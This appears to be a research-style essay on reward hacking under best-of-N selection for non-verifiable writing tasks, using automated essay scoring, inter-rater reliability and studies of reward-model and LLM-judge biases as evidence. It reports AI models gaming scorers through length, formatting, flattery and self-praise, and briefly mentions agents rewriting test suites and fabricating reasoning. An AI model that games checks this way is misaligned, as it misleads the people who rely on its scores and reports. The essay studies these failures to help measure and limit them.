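# Reward hacking when quality is subjective: what automated essay scoring predicts for best-of-N selection

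## Background: selecting texts by an automatic score

Suppose a charity needs a letter to its donors. A language model writes 16 drafts, a second program scores each for quality, and the charity sends the draft with the highest score. Engineers call this procedure best-of-N, where N is the number of outputs generated for one prompt. Sixteen is an ordinary choice of N. Two of the baselines in *ModeX* (2026), a study of open-ended generation, pick from up to 16 candidates. One uses a reward model, a model trained on human preferences to give a text a single score. The other uses an LLM judge, a large language model that scores or compares texts on request, often against a rubric (the written criteria that a rater or judge uses to score). Both are scorers, meaning programs that assign a quality score to a text.

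The charity chooses a letter by a proxy score, which stands in for true quality. True quality is whatever the charity wants the letter to have, and the best available estimate of it is a set of careful human ratings. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes a computable proxy from a "true" reward that usually stays hidden. It compares best-of-N to an auction in which each bidder estimates what an item is worth. The highest bidder tends to be someone who has overestimated the item's value, and so pays too much. Likewise, the top-scoring draft of sixteen ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its score is too high, and the charity can't tell from the proxy score alone how much each contributed.

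Selection pressure is the strength with which a process favours high proxy scores, and in best-of-N it grows with N. If one draft in fifty contains a flourish that the scorer badly overrates, a single draw includes it 2% of the time, 16 draws include it at least once about 28% of the time, and 100 draws about 87%. Selection can lead to reward hacking, in which the proxy score rises without a matching rise in true quality, or at its expense. Some definitions are stricter. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, reserve the term for optimisation that degrades true quality, and Khalaf and colleagues tie it to a threshold, here called the turning point, beyond which true quality falls while the proxy score keeps rising. Some scorers may have no turning point, since the analysis by Khalaf and colleagues allows for cases where more selection keeps helping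 and others where any selection does harm.

A developer can also use the score to train the model, by reinforcement learning, to write texts that score well. Best-of-N doesn't change the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment, describes it as using the reward model to rerank finished responses, with no extra training. Every letter the charity could send is therefore one that the original model might have written on a single try, and setting N to 1 removes the selection. In training, each step builds on the changes made by the previous one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested both methods against imperfect reward models and found that best-of-N stays close to the original model while reinforcement learning moves much further from it. They used a larger reward model as a stand-in for true quality,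 which first rose and then fell with both methods.

### Quality without an answer key

How much this matters depends on whether anyone can check the result by other means. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) calls a task verifiable when correctness can be measured against a definitive ground truth, as with a mathematical solution or executable code. A task is non-verifiable when the criteria are subjective, so the reward has to come from human feedback, a learned preference model or LLM annotations. The donor letter is non-verifiable because competent readers will differ over which draft is best, and their ratings are the only standard.

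Readers can differ a great deal in how they grade the same text. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 readers, including English teachers, lawyers and business executives, grade 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-point scale. 94% of the papers received at least seven of the nine grades, and every paper received at least five. The study deliberately left the grading uncontrolled, so an exam board that trains its raters should see less disagreement. Averaging over many readings removes only the random part of the disagreement, and some pairs of texts may have no true order. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which oversampled its LLM judges sevenfold when comparing pieces of creative writing, acknowledges that repetition evens out a judge's random variation but cannot settle a comparison that is inherently ambiguous.

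With code, a set of tests can check the selector's choices independently. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) examined a selector model that picks an agent's next action by apparent progress, while a separate verifier decides whether the finished task passes. A judge model reviewed all 2,300 passing attempts for tricks such as editing the tests or copying the reference solution. It labelled 17 of them as reward hacking, at most three in any setting, and best-of-N did not significantly raise the rate. Tests can still be gamed. Wang and colleagues describe agents that rewrite the test suite and models that guess a checkable answer and then fabricate the reasoning. But an engineer who suspects such a trick can usually find out by reading the code and writing another test, whereas the only way to check a suspicious letter is to ask more readers.

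Writing tasks, whose quality cannot be verified, make up over 40% of interactions with language models, according to *Beyond Correctness* (2025). Models optimised for open-ended writing without a verifier tend to produce fluent text of low quality (*Aligning Autoresearch*, 2026).

### Three statistics

Research on scorers uses a few statistics, the simplest of which is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. If four drafts have proxy scores of 63, 69, 71 and 77, their mean is 70, and they lie 7, 1, 1 and 7 points away from it. The squares of those distances are 49, 1, 1 and 49, which average 25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 25, or 5. A draft with a score of 80 would therefore lie two standard deviations above the mean. Distances expressed in standard deviations can be compared between scorers that use different scales.

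Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together, from −1 (perfectly opposed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfectly in line). Suppose readers rate the same four drafts 2, 5, 3 and 6 on a six-point scale. To calculate the correlation, we convert each score to its distance from the mean of its set in standard deviations, multiply the two figures for each draft, and average the four products. The result is 0.82. The scorer and the readers agree about the worst and best drafts but disagree about the middle two. Human readers often agree with each other far less. The median correlation between the 53 readers in the study by Diederich and colleagues was 0.31.

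Correlation does not measure whether a machine's scores are too high or too low overall. If humans give four essays 3, 4, 5 and 6 and a machine gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is a perfect 1, although every essay has lost two points. Quadratic weighted kappa falls when scores shift in this way, which is why *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) prioritised it over correlation when comparing studies. As *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) defines it, kappa runs from −1 to 1, corrects for chance agreement and penalises large discrepancies more heavily. The penalty is the square of the gap, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared gap between the paired scores to the average squared gap over every possible pairing of a human score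 with a machine score. For the four essays, these averages are 4 and 6.5, so kappa is 0.38. If the machine scored each essay only one point too low, the averages would be 1 and 3.5, and kappa would be 0.71.

Researchers usually compute such figures over a large pool of texts, but best-of-N requires ranking the drafts for a single prompt correctly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) studied a judge whose scores correlated 0.47 with the reference labels overall but only 0.27 within prompts. Landesberg gives the example of a prompt with four candidates whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same score, the selection is random and the expected quality is about 0.74, compared with 0.90 for the best candidate. The same judge can still have a fairly high overall correlation if its scores track which prompts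 are easy.

### Essay scoring since the 1960s

For about sixty years, educational testers have worked with automatic scores for open-ended writing. An essay scorer is a program that predicts the grade human raters would give an essay. The earliest was Project Essay Grade (PEG), which Ellis Page began at the University of Connecticut in December 1964 and first described in print in 1966. In a 1967 paper, *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, Page coined the terms "trin" and "prox". A trin is an intrinsic quality that a human judge cares about, such as aptness of word choice. A prox is something a computer can measure that approximates or correlates with a trin, such as the proportion of uncommon words.

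To build PEG, clerks typed 272 essays by school students onto punched cards, and at least four teachers judged each essay's overall quality. A program then measured 30 proxes, including the number of commas, the length of the essay and the variation in word length. Multiple regression found the weighted sum of these measurements that best predicted the teachers' judgements, and this sum correlated .71 with them. For a harder test, Page derived weights from 138 essays and used them to score 138 essays by other students. Page then listed the correlations among five unlabelled judges, four teachers and the computer, and invited readers to guess which was which. The correlations ran from .44 to .61, and Page considered the five judges indistinguishable for practical purposes.

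So the program's grades could pass for those of one more teacher. Averaging probably helped, since a formula fitted to several teachers' grades picks up what the grades have in common and drops each teacher's quirks. The result is not evidence that the program understood the essays. Page acknowledged that it largely ignored order and sequence, and shuffling an essay's sentences would have left most of the 30 measurements unchanged. According to Blood's 2011 review, *Automated Essay Scoring*, Page did not mind whether his indicators looked valid under any theory of writing, as long as they predicted the human score.

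Page then put the project aside. Students wrote in longhand and the personal computer did not exist. "The world was not yet ready for it," he told Education Week (1995). In the mid-1990s the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the TOEFL test of English and the GRE test for graduate admissions, developed e-rater. Like Page's program, it predicts human grades by multiple regression, but its language processing can pick up features such as grammatical errors. A rival, Intelligent Essay Assessor, ignored style and used statistical patterns in vocabulary to compare an essay's content with texts of known quality.

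These engines were attractive because there were so many essays to score. More than 655,000 people took the GRE in 2012 and wrote over 1.3 million essays, according to Zhang's *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (2013). ETS nonetheless kept human raters in both of its large exams. E-rater's score counted towards the TOEFL result together with human ratings, while in the GRE it served as a check score, used only to determine whether a human score needed a second human reading. Later engines replaced hand-made features with neural networks that learn their own, as Lottridge, Ormerod and Jafari describe in a chapter of Yaneva and von Davier's *Advancing Natural Language Processing in Educational Assessment* (2023). The procedure for building and testing an engine stayed much as Page had left it. Trained raters score a sample of essays, and developers fit the engine to part of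 the sample, then judge whether it is good enough by its agreement with the human scores on the rest.

Texas has used an automated engine to grade open-ended answers in its school exams since December 2023, with humans reviewing a quarter of the scores, according to *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026). Officials estimate that scoring by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. Requests to rescore reading exams rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 64,489 in spring 2026, and the state raised more than 13,300 of the contested spring 2026 scores. These figures don't measure the engine's error rate, because schools choose which results to contest and humans had originally given 42% of the scores that were raised.

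The newest graders are general-purpose language models, which can score an essay from a rubric without being fitted to earlier grades. Li and colleagues gathered 65 studies of such graders from January 2022 to August 2025 and found kappas from 0.00 to 0.97, most of them above 0.30. This range is too wide to support general claims about LLM graders, so each combination of model, task and instructions needs its own check. These checks may also go out of date. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4's correlation with human raters declined between two dates, which suggests that model updates can disrupt scoring.

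Even high agreement between markers would not show that a score measures writing ability. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026), written after a year of using AI judges on pupils' work, gives the example of a ten-word spelling test. Markers would agree almost perfectly on the score, but it would reveal little about whether the pupil can write.

This is relevant to the sixteen letters because an essay scorer, like a reward model, is trained to approximate human judgement. Zhang points out that a scoring engine trained on human grades can learn the raters' biases along with their standards. Test takers want high marks and can pad an essay or use long words to get them, so testing organisations have had to study what happens to scores once writers adapt. A language model drafting a letter need not have such a motive, and under best-of-N it gets no feedback from the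 scorer. Selection still produces a similar effect, as if a candidate could hand in sixteen essays and have only the highest mark count. Training on the score is closer to a candidate sitting the exam thousands of times and adjusting after every mark.

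## Setting the human standard when readers disagree

To test whether its scorer picks good letters, the charity needs to compare it with human ratings, so it has to decide what the raters should rate. Testing organisations begin with the construct, the quality or ability a score is meant to measure. *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014), for example, includes a study of which writing tasks matter for academic success. The charity might define its construct as how well a letter gives past donors an honest and persuasive reason to give again. Raters using this definition would credit elegant prose only as far as it persuades, and would mark a letter down for an invented anecdote, however moving.

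The rubric then describes levels of the construct in terms that a rater can apply. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals from 1 to 5. For overall quality, a 1 was comparable to a typical language model's output and a 5 to a proposal from a full-time safety researcher. The raters also had instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question behind it. Exclusions like this are worth writing down because raters who have no instruction on a point will make up different rules.

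Raters should belong to the audience for the texts or know it well. Training them takes time and money, since they usually score sample texts with agreed grades, discuss the ones they got wrong and pass a test before they start. At least two raters should then score each text without seeing each other's grades or the proxy score. On the GRE, a second person reads an essay only if e-rater disagrees with the first, and a third reads it if the two humans differ by more than a point. This saves money in a live exam, but it is a poor way to judge a scorer, because nobody rereads the essays on which e-rater and the first rater agree, and both may be wrong about some of those. The charity needs two human ratings of each text in a random sample.

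The last step is to estimate each text's true score, the average rating it would get from all qualified raters. The usual model treats a rating as the true score plus a random error. If the raters are equally good and their errors are independent, the correlation r between two raters equals the reliability of a single rating, which is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between texts. Averaging k ratings raises the reliability to kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), so if r is .74, the average of two ratings has a reliability of .85. Suppose the mean grade in a pool of essays is 3.5 and two raters give one essay an average of 5.5. The best estimate of its true score is 3.5 + .85 × 2, or 5.2. The estimate is below the raw average because an essay with very high ratings was probably rated too generously. With such estimates, testers can use a statistic called PRMSE (proportional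 reduction in mean-squared error) to measure a scorer's accuracy against true scores instead of single ratings.

### How closely trained readers agree

*Performance of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring* (Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani, 2010) reports correlations between two human raters on large samples of GRE and TOEFL essays. The correlation was .74 on the GRE's issue essays, in which candidates take a position on a general question, .79 on its argument essays, in which they criticise someone else's reasoning, and .70 on TOEFL essays. These are far above the median of .31 among the 53 uncontrolled readers whom Diederich and colleagues studied in 1961, although the essays and scales also differed.

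Trained raters would probably agree less about the charity's drafts than about exam essays, because exam candidates range from weak writers to excellent ones, while sixteen drafts from one model tend to be similar. Suppose the drafts' true scores have half the standard deviation of the issue essays' true scores, and the raters make errors of the same size. The true-score variance falls to a quarter, from .74 to .185, while the error variance stays at .26. Reliability therefore drops to .185 / .445, or .42. The table applies the averaging formula to all three cases.

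| Ratings averaged | GRE issue essays | Drafts half as varied | Readers in the 1961 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .74 | .42 | .31 |
| 2 | .85 | .59 | .47 |
| 4 | .92 | .74 | .64 |
| 8 | .96 | .85 | .78 |

Two ratings per text may be enough for an exam, but the charity would need eight to rank its drafts equally well.

A scorer can agree with a human rater better than a second human does. On issue essays, Attali and colleagues found a correlation of .79 between e-rater and one human, against .74 between two humans. This can happen because a human's grade is the true score plus random error. Comparing two humans involves random error from both, while comparing e-rater with a human involves it from only one. In the simple model, a single rating correlates with the true score at the square root of the reliability. The reliability here is the .74 correlation between two humans, and its square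 root is .86. A scorer that predicted true scores perfectly would therefore correlate .86 with one rater, and no scorer could be expected to do better. E-rater's .79 implies a correlation of about .92 with the true score (.79 / .86), higher than a single human's .86.

By this measure, e-rater predicts the consensus of raters better than a single rater does. The consensus includes any mistake that most raters make, so this result doesn't show that e-rater judges writing better than people do.

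A fairer comparison holds people and programs to the same standard. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) has four LLM judges score 70 research proposals and compares their scores with the combined ratings of a human panel. Its reference point is how well individual reviewers agree with the panel. Anyone who copies this design should leave a reviewer's own ratings out of the panel average when measuring that reviewer's agreement, because including them inflates the result.

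A model's rate of agreement with human judges is hard to interpret without knowing how often the judges agree with each other. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for stories partly on more than 4,000 pairs that professional screenwriters had judged. The model matched screenwriters' preferences 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That would make it about as good as another screenwriter if two screenwriters agree on 70% of such pairs, but much worse if they agree on 90%.

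### Shortcuts that raters share

Averaging scores does not remove errors that the raters share, so a scorer trained on the averages learns those errors as if they were part of what the scores are meant to measure.

Attali and colleagues studied how much an essay's content contributed to its grade. They compared a generic version of e-rater, which applies one formula to every topic, with versions fitted to each topic and versions that also measured topic-specific vocabulary. The vocabulary features added almost nothing to the prediction of human grades, and they concluded that raters gave content little weight. This evidence is indirect because vocabulary is a crude measure of content. An essay can use all the expected words and make no sense, or argue well in unexpected ones, so raters may have rewarded good arguments that the features could not detect. Either way, an engine fitted to these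 grades is likely to give little weight to what an essay says.

In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Perelman combined data on essay length and grades from College Board reports, a study by Milo Beckman and his own tests at MIT. Length accounted for 40–60% of the variance in human grades when students had 25 minutes, about 20% when they had an hour, and 10% or less when they had 72 hours. The 25-minute figures correspond to correlations of about .63 to .77, so for those essays a word count predicts a rater's grade roughly as well as a second rater does on the GRE or TOEFL. Attali and Burstein, who worked on e-rater, had conceded in 2006 that a program measuring only length could agree with humans almost as well as humans agree with each other, but they added that such a system is clearly not valid.

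Perelman attributes the correlation between length and score to the short exam, in which students write about something they may never have considered and those who write the most tend to score highest. The figures do not prove that raters rewarded length itself. A student with more ideas and better command of English will also write more in 25 minutes, so length may have been a real sign of ability. Students with three days and a set word limit all hand in essays of similar length, which by itself would weaken the correlation. But a scorer trained on the 25-minute grades would learn to reward length whether or not the raters did. A language model can easily write another four paragraphs, so length is no longer a sign of ability among its drafts.

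Perelman also explains how examiners got raters to agree. Carl Brigham, who ran college entrance exams in the early twentieth century, was unhappy with how little raters agreed. After the Second World War, testers raised agreement by setting a single question, grading on a rubric-based scale and severely limiting the writing time. In Perelman's account, these changes made scores more consistent by making the test a worse measure of writing. The charity could do the same by telling its raters to check only for a greeting, a named beneficiary and a clear request. The raters would agree almost perfectly, and the scorer would learn to find letters that contain all three.

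### Experts on AI research proposals

Baig and colleagues faced a task closer to the charity's, because a language model wrote every text and no answer key existed. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 AI safety research proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field rated the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. The researchers first scored the proposals alone and stated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Then they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For each preference, Baig and colleagues checked whether the two researchers in the other pair agreed.

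Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, which was 49% afterwards. It does seem to have made strong confidence a better guide, since agreement among strongly held preferences was 59% before discussion and 68% after. Averaging two partners' original scores gave 57% agreement, which was no improvement. These percentages rest on a few dozen comparisons each, but they suggest that talking can correct errors that averaging leaves in place, such as a misread proposal.

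The benchmark includes only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion and that separated two proposals by at least two points. No proposal appears in more than ten pairs. The researchers spent about 90 hours on rating and discussion, which yielded 92 pairs. The other researchers' scores implied the same preference 77% of the time, which is the estimate of human performance. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of pairs, and the lowest score was about 41%. With 92 pairs, luck could plausibly explain any score within about ten points of 50%. Fable 5 is at the edge of that range, and every other frontier model tested is within it.

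As with essays, a judge could match the labels more often than other humans do. If the labels and the other researchers' scores were equally accurate and their errors independent, each would be right about 87% of the time (.87² + .13² is roughly .77), and a perfect judge would match 87% of the labels. The gap between Fable 5 and a perfect judge is therefore probably wider than the 17 points between Fable 5's 60% and the researchers' 77%.

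The models erred partly because they did not follow the rubric. They were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, yet for pairs of proposals on the same question, this was the deciding factor in their stated reasons 42% of the time. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on 18 such pairs. Giving an LLM judge the human raters' rubric therefore doesn't guarantee that it will apply the same standard.

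Baig and colleagues also describe a case where the human standard failed. In a side experiment, researchers compared the model's proposals with paraphrased human ones, without a discussion stage or confidence ratings. Each set won about half the time, but the researchers also agreed with one another only about half the time, and Baig and colleagues attribute the result mostly to noise. Raters choosing at random would have produced the same tie between any two sets of proposals, so the tie is weak evidence that the model had reached human level.

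### Noise and differences of taste

Raters sometimes disagree because one of them is tired or skips a paragraph, and averaging more ratings reduces that noise. They can also disagree because they have lasting differences in what they value. Suppose half the charity's donors want figures and half want a story. On a six-point scale, a letter full of figures gets 6 from the first half and 2 from the second, and a letter built around a story gets 2 and 6. Both average 4. A third letter, with a few figures and a short anecdote, gets 5 and 4. It wins with an average of 4.5, although neither half likes it best. Asking a thousand more donors would make that average more precise, but it still wouldn't show that the two halves want different letters.

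One way to tell noise from taste is to have raters grade some of the same texts again a few weeks later. A rater who contradicts their earlier grades is noisy, while one who repeats them and still differs from a colleague probably has a different standard. Another way is to look for groups of raters who agree with each other more than with everyone else. Diederich and colleagues found five such groups among their 53 readers, which gave most weight to ideas, form, flavour, mechanics and wording respectively. So some of the disagreement in that study was taste, and the .31 column in the table overstates what averaging can do. As ratings accumulate, the average approaches a blend of the five standards, weighted by how many raters from each group the charity happened to recruit.

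Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and had a language model classify the main cause of each of 129 disagreements. In 32% of cases someone had misread the proposal, the text had confused both researchers, or one of them did not know of relevant earlier work. Better writing or more careful reading could fix most of these. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would generalise. Future experiments might settle these. In 21% the researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. One pair split over a proposal that one researcher valued as a simple first step and the other found unoriginal. They came to understand each other's views by talking but kept their rankings. A disagreement that remains after such a conversation is good evidence of a difference in taste, so raters should be free to leave a discussion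 without a common score.

### Whose standard, and how fine a ranking

A single proxy score can't satisfy raters who want different things. The simplest course is to choose one audience and recruit raters only from it. The charity could decide that the letter is for long-standing donors and accept that newer ones may like it less. This choice is easy to defend if the charity states it openly. If the charity recruits whoever is available, it is still choosing an audience, but it doesn't know which one.

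It could also keep separate scores for each group. Best-of-N can then use the same sixteen drafts to choose one letter for donors who want figures and another for those who want a story. Each group needs enough ratings to make its scores reliable, so having two groups roughly doubles the number of ratings needed. If only one letter can go out, separate scores at least show which group it suits less.

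Some drafts will be too close to rank, whatever the audience. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point and a correlation of .74 between raters, the error in one rating has a standard deviation of about half a point (√.26). The error in the difference between two texts with two ratings each is just as large. If the drafts are half as varied as exam essays and their quality follows a bell curve, the best of sixteen is on average only about 0.2 points better than the second best. Each draft would need about twelve ratings to bring the error in the difference down to 0.2 points, and the raters would still often put the two in the wrong order. It makes more sense to call them tied and choose between them on other grounds, such as length or a manager's preference.

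Leaving out close calls also makes agreement look better. When Baig and colleagues required a gap of two points instead of one, agreement on strongly held preferences rose from 68% to 83%, but the number of pairs fell from 58 to 18. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a benchmark of taste in long tasks, reviewers supported the labels in 170 of 172 judgements. That count excludes responses without a clear preference, and one filter had already removed every question on which the judge models were not unanimous. Such filters are reasonable for testing whether a model can detect clear differences, but best-of-N has to choose among the drafts it gets, and the best ones are usually similar. The charity should therefore rate some close pairs as well as clear ones, and report the scorer's agreement with its raters separately for each.

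## Finding which features the score rewards

Human ratings can show the charity how often its scorer picks a weak letter, but not which features earned that letter its score. Ellis Page called the qualities readers value trins and the features a computer can count proxes. How well a prox tracks its trin depends on who is writing. Among ordinary writers, a high count of uncommon words goes with good diction, because people who choose words well usually know a lot of them. Someone who swaps in rare words from a thesaurus gets the same count without the diction. Testing specialists call a feature construct-irrelevant if it affects the score but isn't part of the construct, the quality the test is meant to measure. Nearly every prox is construct-irrelevant by that definition, but this does little harm as long as the prox and its trin rise and fall together.

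### What e-rater counts

E-rater is a good example because ETS has published its features and formula. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a version with ten features. Four are error rates for grammar, usage, mechanics (such as missing punctuation and typing errors) and style. Style errors include repeated words, passive sentences and very long or very short sentences. E-rater adds one to each error count, divides by the number of words in the essay and takes the logarithm. Adding one avoids taking the logarithm of zero when an essay has no errors of a given kind, but it also slightly favours long essays. A 200-word essay with no grammar errors gets a rate of 1/200 before the logarithm, the same as a 400-word essay with one error (2/400).

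Two features, organisation and development, describe an essay's structure. A program trained on annotated essays first labels the introduction, thesis, main ideas, supporting ideas and conclusion. The organisation feature compares these elements with a standard five-paragraph essay, which has an introduction, three main points with a supporting idea each, and a conclusion. A missing element lowers the feature's value, but a fourth main point doesn't raise it. The development feature reflects the average length of the elements.

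Two more features measure how rare the essay's words are and how many letters they have on average. The last two compare its vocabulary with that of graded essays on the same topic. One records which of the six grade levels has the most similar vocabulary, and the other records how similar the essay's vocabulary is to that of the best essays. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) lists sentence variety and the correct use of prepositions among the features of later versions, and a 2016 update added measures of coherence, overall grammaticality and the use of source material.

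To score an essay, e-rater measures how many standard deviations each feature is from its mean, takes a weighted average, and rescales the result to match the mean and spread of one human rater's grades. The weights usually come from a linear regression on human grades, as they did in Page's program. For seventh-grade essays, organisation had 33% of the total weight and development 20%. An essay one standard deviation above the mean on both, and average on everything else, would have a weighted average of .33 + .20, or .53. If these averages have a standard deviation of .6 across all essays, and human grades have a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2, the essay scores 3.5 + (.53 / .6) × 1.2, or about 4.6.

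Organisation and development, which earned this essay its extra point, also reflect its length. Attali and Burstein took care to make each feature fairly independent of length, and their list includes no word count. But the number of elements multiplied by their average length gives the total length, so a formula that rewards both will reward longer essays. For example, an essay with eight elements grows from 240 words to 400 when their average length rises from 30 words to 50.

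None of the ten features depends on whether an essay's claims are true or its conclusions follow. If a student changes "the treaty ended the war" to "the treaty began the war", the number of errors, the outline and the average word length all stay the same. The two features for topic vocabulary would barely change, and they had only 15% of the weight on average. The coherence measure from 2016 relies on transition words and chains of related words, so it might detect an abrupt change of subject but not a false premise. Test takers can exploit these gaps deliberately, but sincere, confused students also benefit from them.

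### Expert weights and fitted weights

If regression puts too much weight on the wrong features, writing experts could set the weights instead. Bennett and Ben-Simon (2005), in *Toward Theoretically Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, tried this with essays from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US testing programme. Ten experts in two committees proposed weights for e-rater's writing dimensions. At first, the committees' weights were closer to each other than to the regression weights. After one committee saw the regression weights, its own moved closer to them. Bennett and Ben-Simon compared the resulting scores on two essays from each of 1,255 eighth-grade students and on 300 responses to each of four topics.

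The weights set by the committee that had seen the fitted weights produced scores much like the ordinary engine's. The other committee's weights produced scores that were lower on average than human grades. Compared with scores from the fitted weights, these scores also correlated less with human grades and matched them exactly much less often.

Regression weights are fitted to reproduce human grades, including any shortcuts the raters took, so they were bound to do well in this comparison. Their success does not prove that the second committee was wrong about writing. It is more worrying that scores from the committee's weights were less consistent than human grades between two essays by the same student. The experts may have been thinking about trins while setting weights for proxes. Someone who believes that organisation matters a great deal will put a large weight on e-rater's measure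 of it, even if that measure is too crude to justify the weight.

Bennett and Ben-Simon recommended starting from the fitted weights and moving them only somewhat towards the experts' view. Attali and Burstein applied one fixed set of weights to school essays and to two graduate and language exams, and the resulting scores agreed with human raters about as well as scores from weights fitted to each programme. Quite different formulas can therefore predict grades equally well, even though some reward padding more than others, so a developer may lose little accuracy by reducing the weight of an easily faked feature. In an earlier version of e-rater that did count words, ETS set the weight for length by judgement to keep it from dominating the score.

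### What reward models and LLM judges reward

Researchers can't read a reward model's features directly, as they can with e-rater, because the model learns them in training and stores them across its whole network. A false claim or a broken argument can change its score, but surface features may change it too. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) treats an LLM judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bias term and random noise. Researchers have to discover the bias term by experiment.

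Length is the best-known of these features. People who compare pairs of answers choose the longer one more often than not, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), so a reward model trained on their choices can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote answers to strengthen one feature at a time, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Four reward models and three LLM judges also chose between the versions. On average, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39% of comparisons.

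The models chose the version with lists 89.5% of the time. People often liked lists too, so the reward models disagreed with them in only about 15% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. LLM judges chose the flattering version in about 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half. The people in these comparisons were judging answers to questions, so the charity cannot assume that its donors share their tastes. For example, bullet points may suit an explanation of the health benefits of exercise but spoil an appeal for money.

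Bharadwaj and colleagues also searched 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the reward models for the source of the bias. Where only one of two answers used list formatting, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. In the pairs with edited features, the features correlated on average at −.12 with people's choices and +.36 with those of a strong reward model. The reward model seems to have greatly exaggerated a modest tendency in its training data.

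Tone can also mislead a judge. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) includes tests of whether judges prefer confident statements to hedged ones (assertiveness) and whether emotional tone sways them (sentiment). Some judges also reward text that praises itself, for instance by ending with a statement that it has fully met every requirement. Wang and colleagues cite several reports of models that learned to praise their own answers during training. In their own experiment on following instructions, before the model began to exploit self-praise, the odds of finding it in a successful answer were about half (0.53) the odds for an unsuccessful one.

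Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, tested nine models on 150 samples from RubricBench, a benchmark for judging against rubrics, with 50 samples each for length, formatting and tone bias. Without a rubric, the models' average accuracy was 48% on length, 42% on formatting and 51% on tone, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o-Mini scored 24% on length and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 28% on formatting, both below chance. Yu and colleagues note that most models were more accurate on tone, but an average of 51% is no evidence that they could disregard tone. Each figure for a single model rests on 50 samples, so chance alone could move it by about 14 points in either direction.

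With a rubric, the averages rose to 75%, 70% and 78%, and every model improved on all three biases. This is more encouraging than the result from Baig and colleagues, whose judges still relied on a criterion despite instructions in the rubric to set it aside. The best model with a rubric, GPT-OSS-120B, still got 16% of the samples wrong. Because Yu and colleagues picked samples that would expose bias, these figures don't estimate how often a judge errs on ordinary drafts.

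The charity can build a similar test from ratings it already has. *BiasReducer* (2026) takes pairs of answers that people have compared and keeps those in which one answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the other, has at least as much formatting, and was not preferred. A scorer that relies on length and formatting will do badly on these pairs.

An LLM judge may also favour text it wrote itself. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce this preference and could make it worse. This preference does most harm where people still do better work than the model, because the judge could pass over the better work. For example, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that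 Epoch expects of its employees.

If a model has learned a mistaken idea of good prose, the mistake will affect both what it writes and how it scores, so it can favour its own writing without recognising it. When the same model writes all sixteen letters, the mistake changes their ranking because the drafts that show it most clearly get the most credit, whereas a flat bonus for the model's own work would raise every score equally. Using a judge from another developer should help, unless both models learned the same mistake from similar data.

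The table compares e-rater's features with those of reward models and LLM judges. A dash means the work described above includes no close counterpart.

| In e-rater | In reward models and LLM judges | Why it tracks quality in ordinary text | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation and development, which together track length | Length | Able writers with more to say write more in the time allowed | Extra words cost the writer nothing |
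| Match to a five-paragraph outline | Lists and other formatting | Clear thinkers tend to arrange their points | A template supplies the arrangement |
| Rare and long words | Jargon | Well-read people and experts know more terms | The writer replaces plain words that were just as exact |
| Vocabulary of top essays on the topic | Particular words that a judge favours | People who know a subject use its terms | The terms appear without a sound argument |
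| Few errors | – | Careful and fluent writers make fewer | Nearly every draft is free of errors |
| Sentence variety | – | Skilled writers suit the sentence to the thought | The writer varies sentences for show |
| – | Vagueness | A broad answer covers more and contains fewer outright mistakes | The reader needs specifics |
| – | Confident tone | People who know the answer hedge less | The writer sounds certain about everything |
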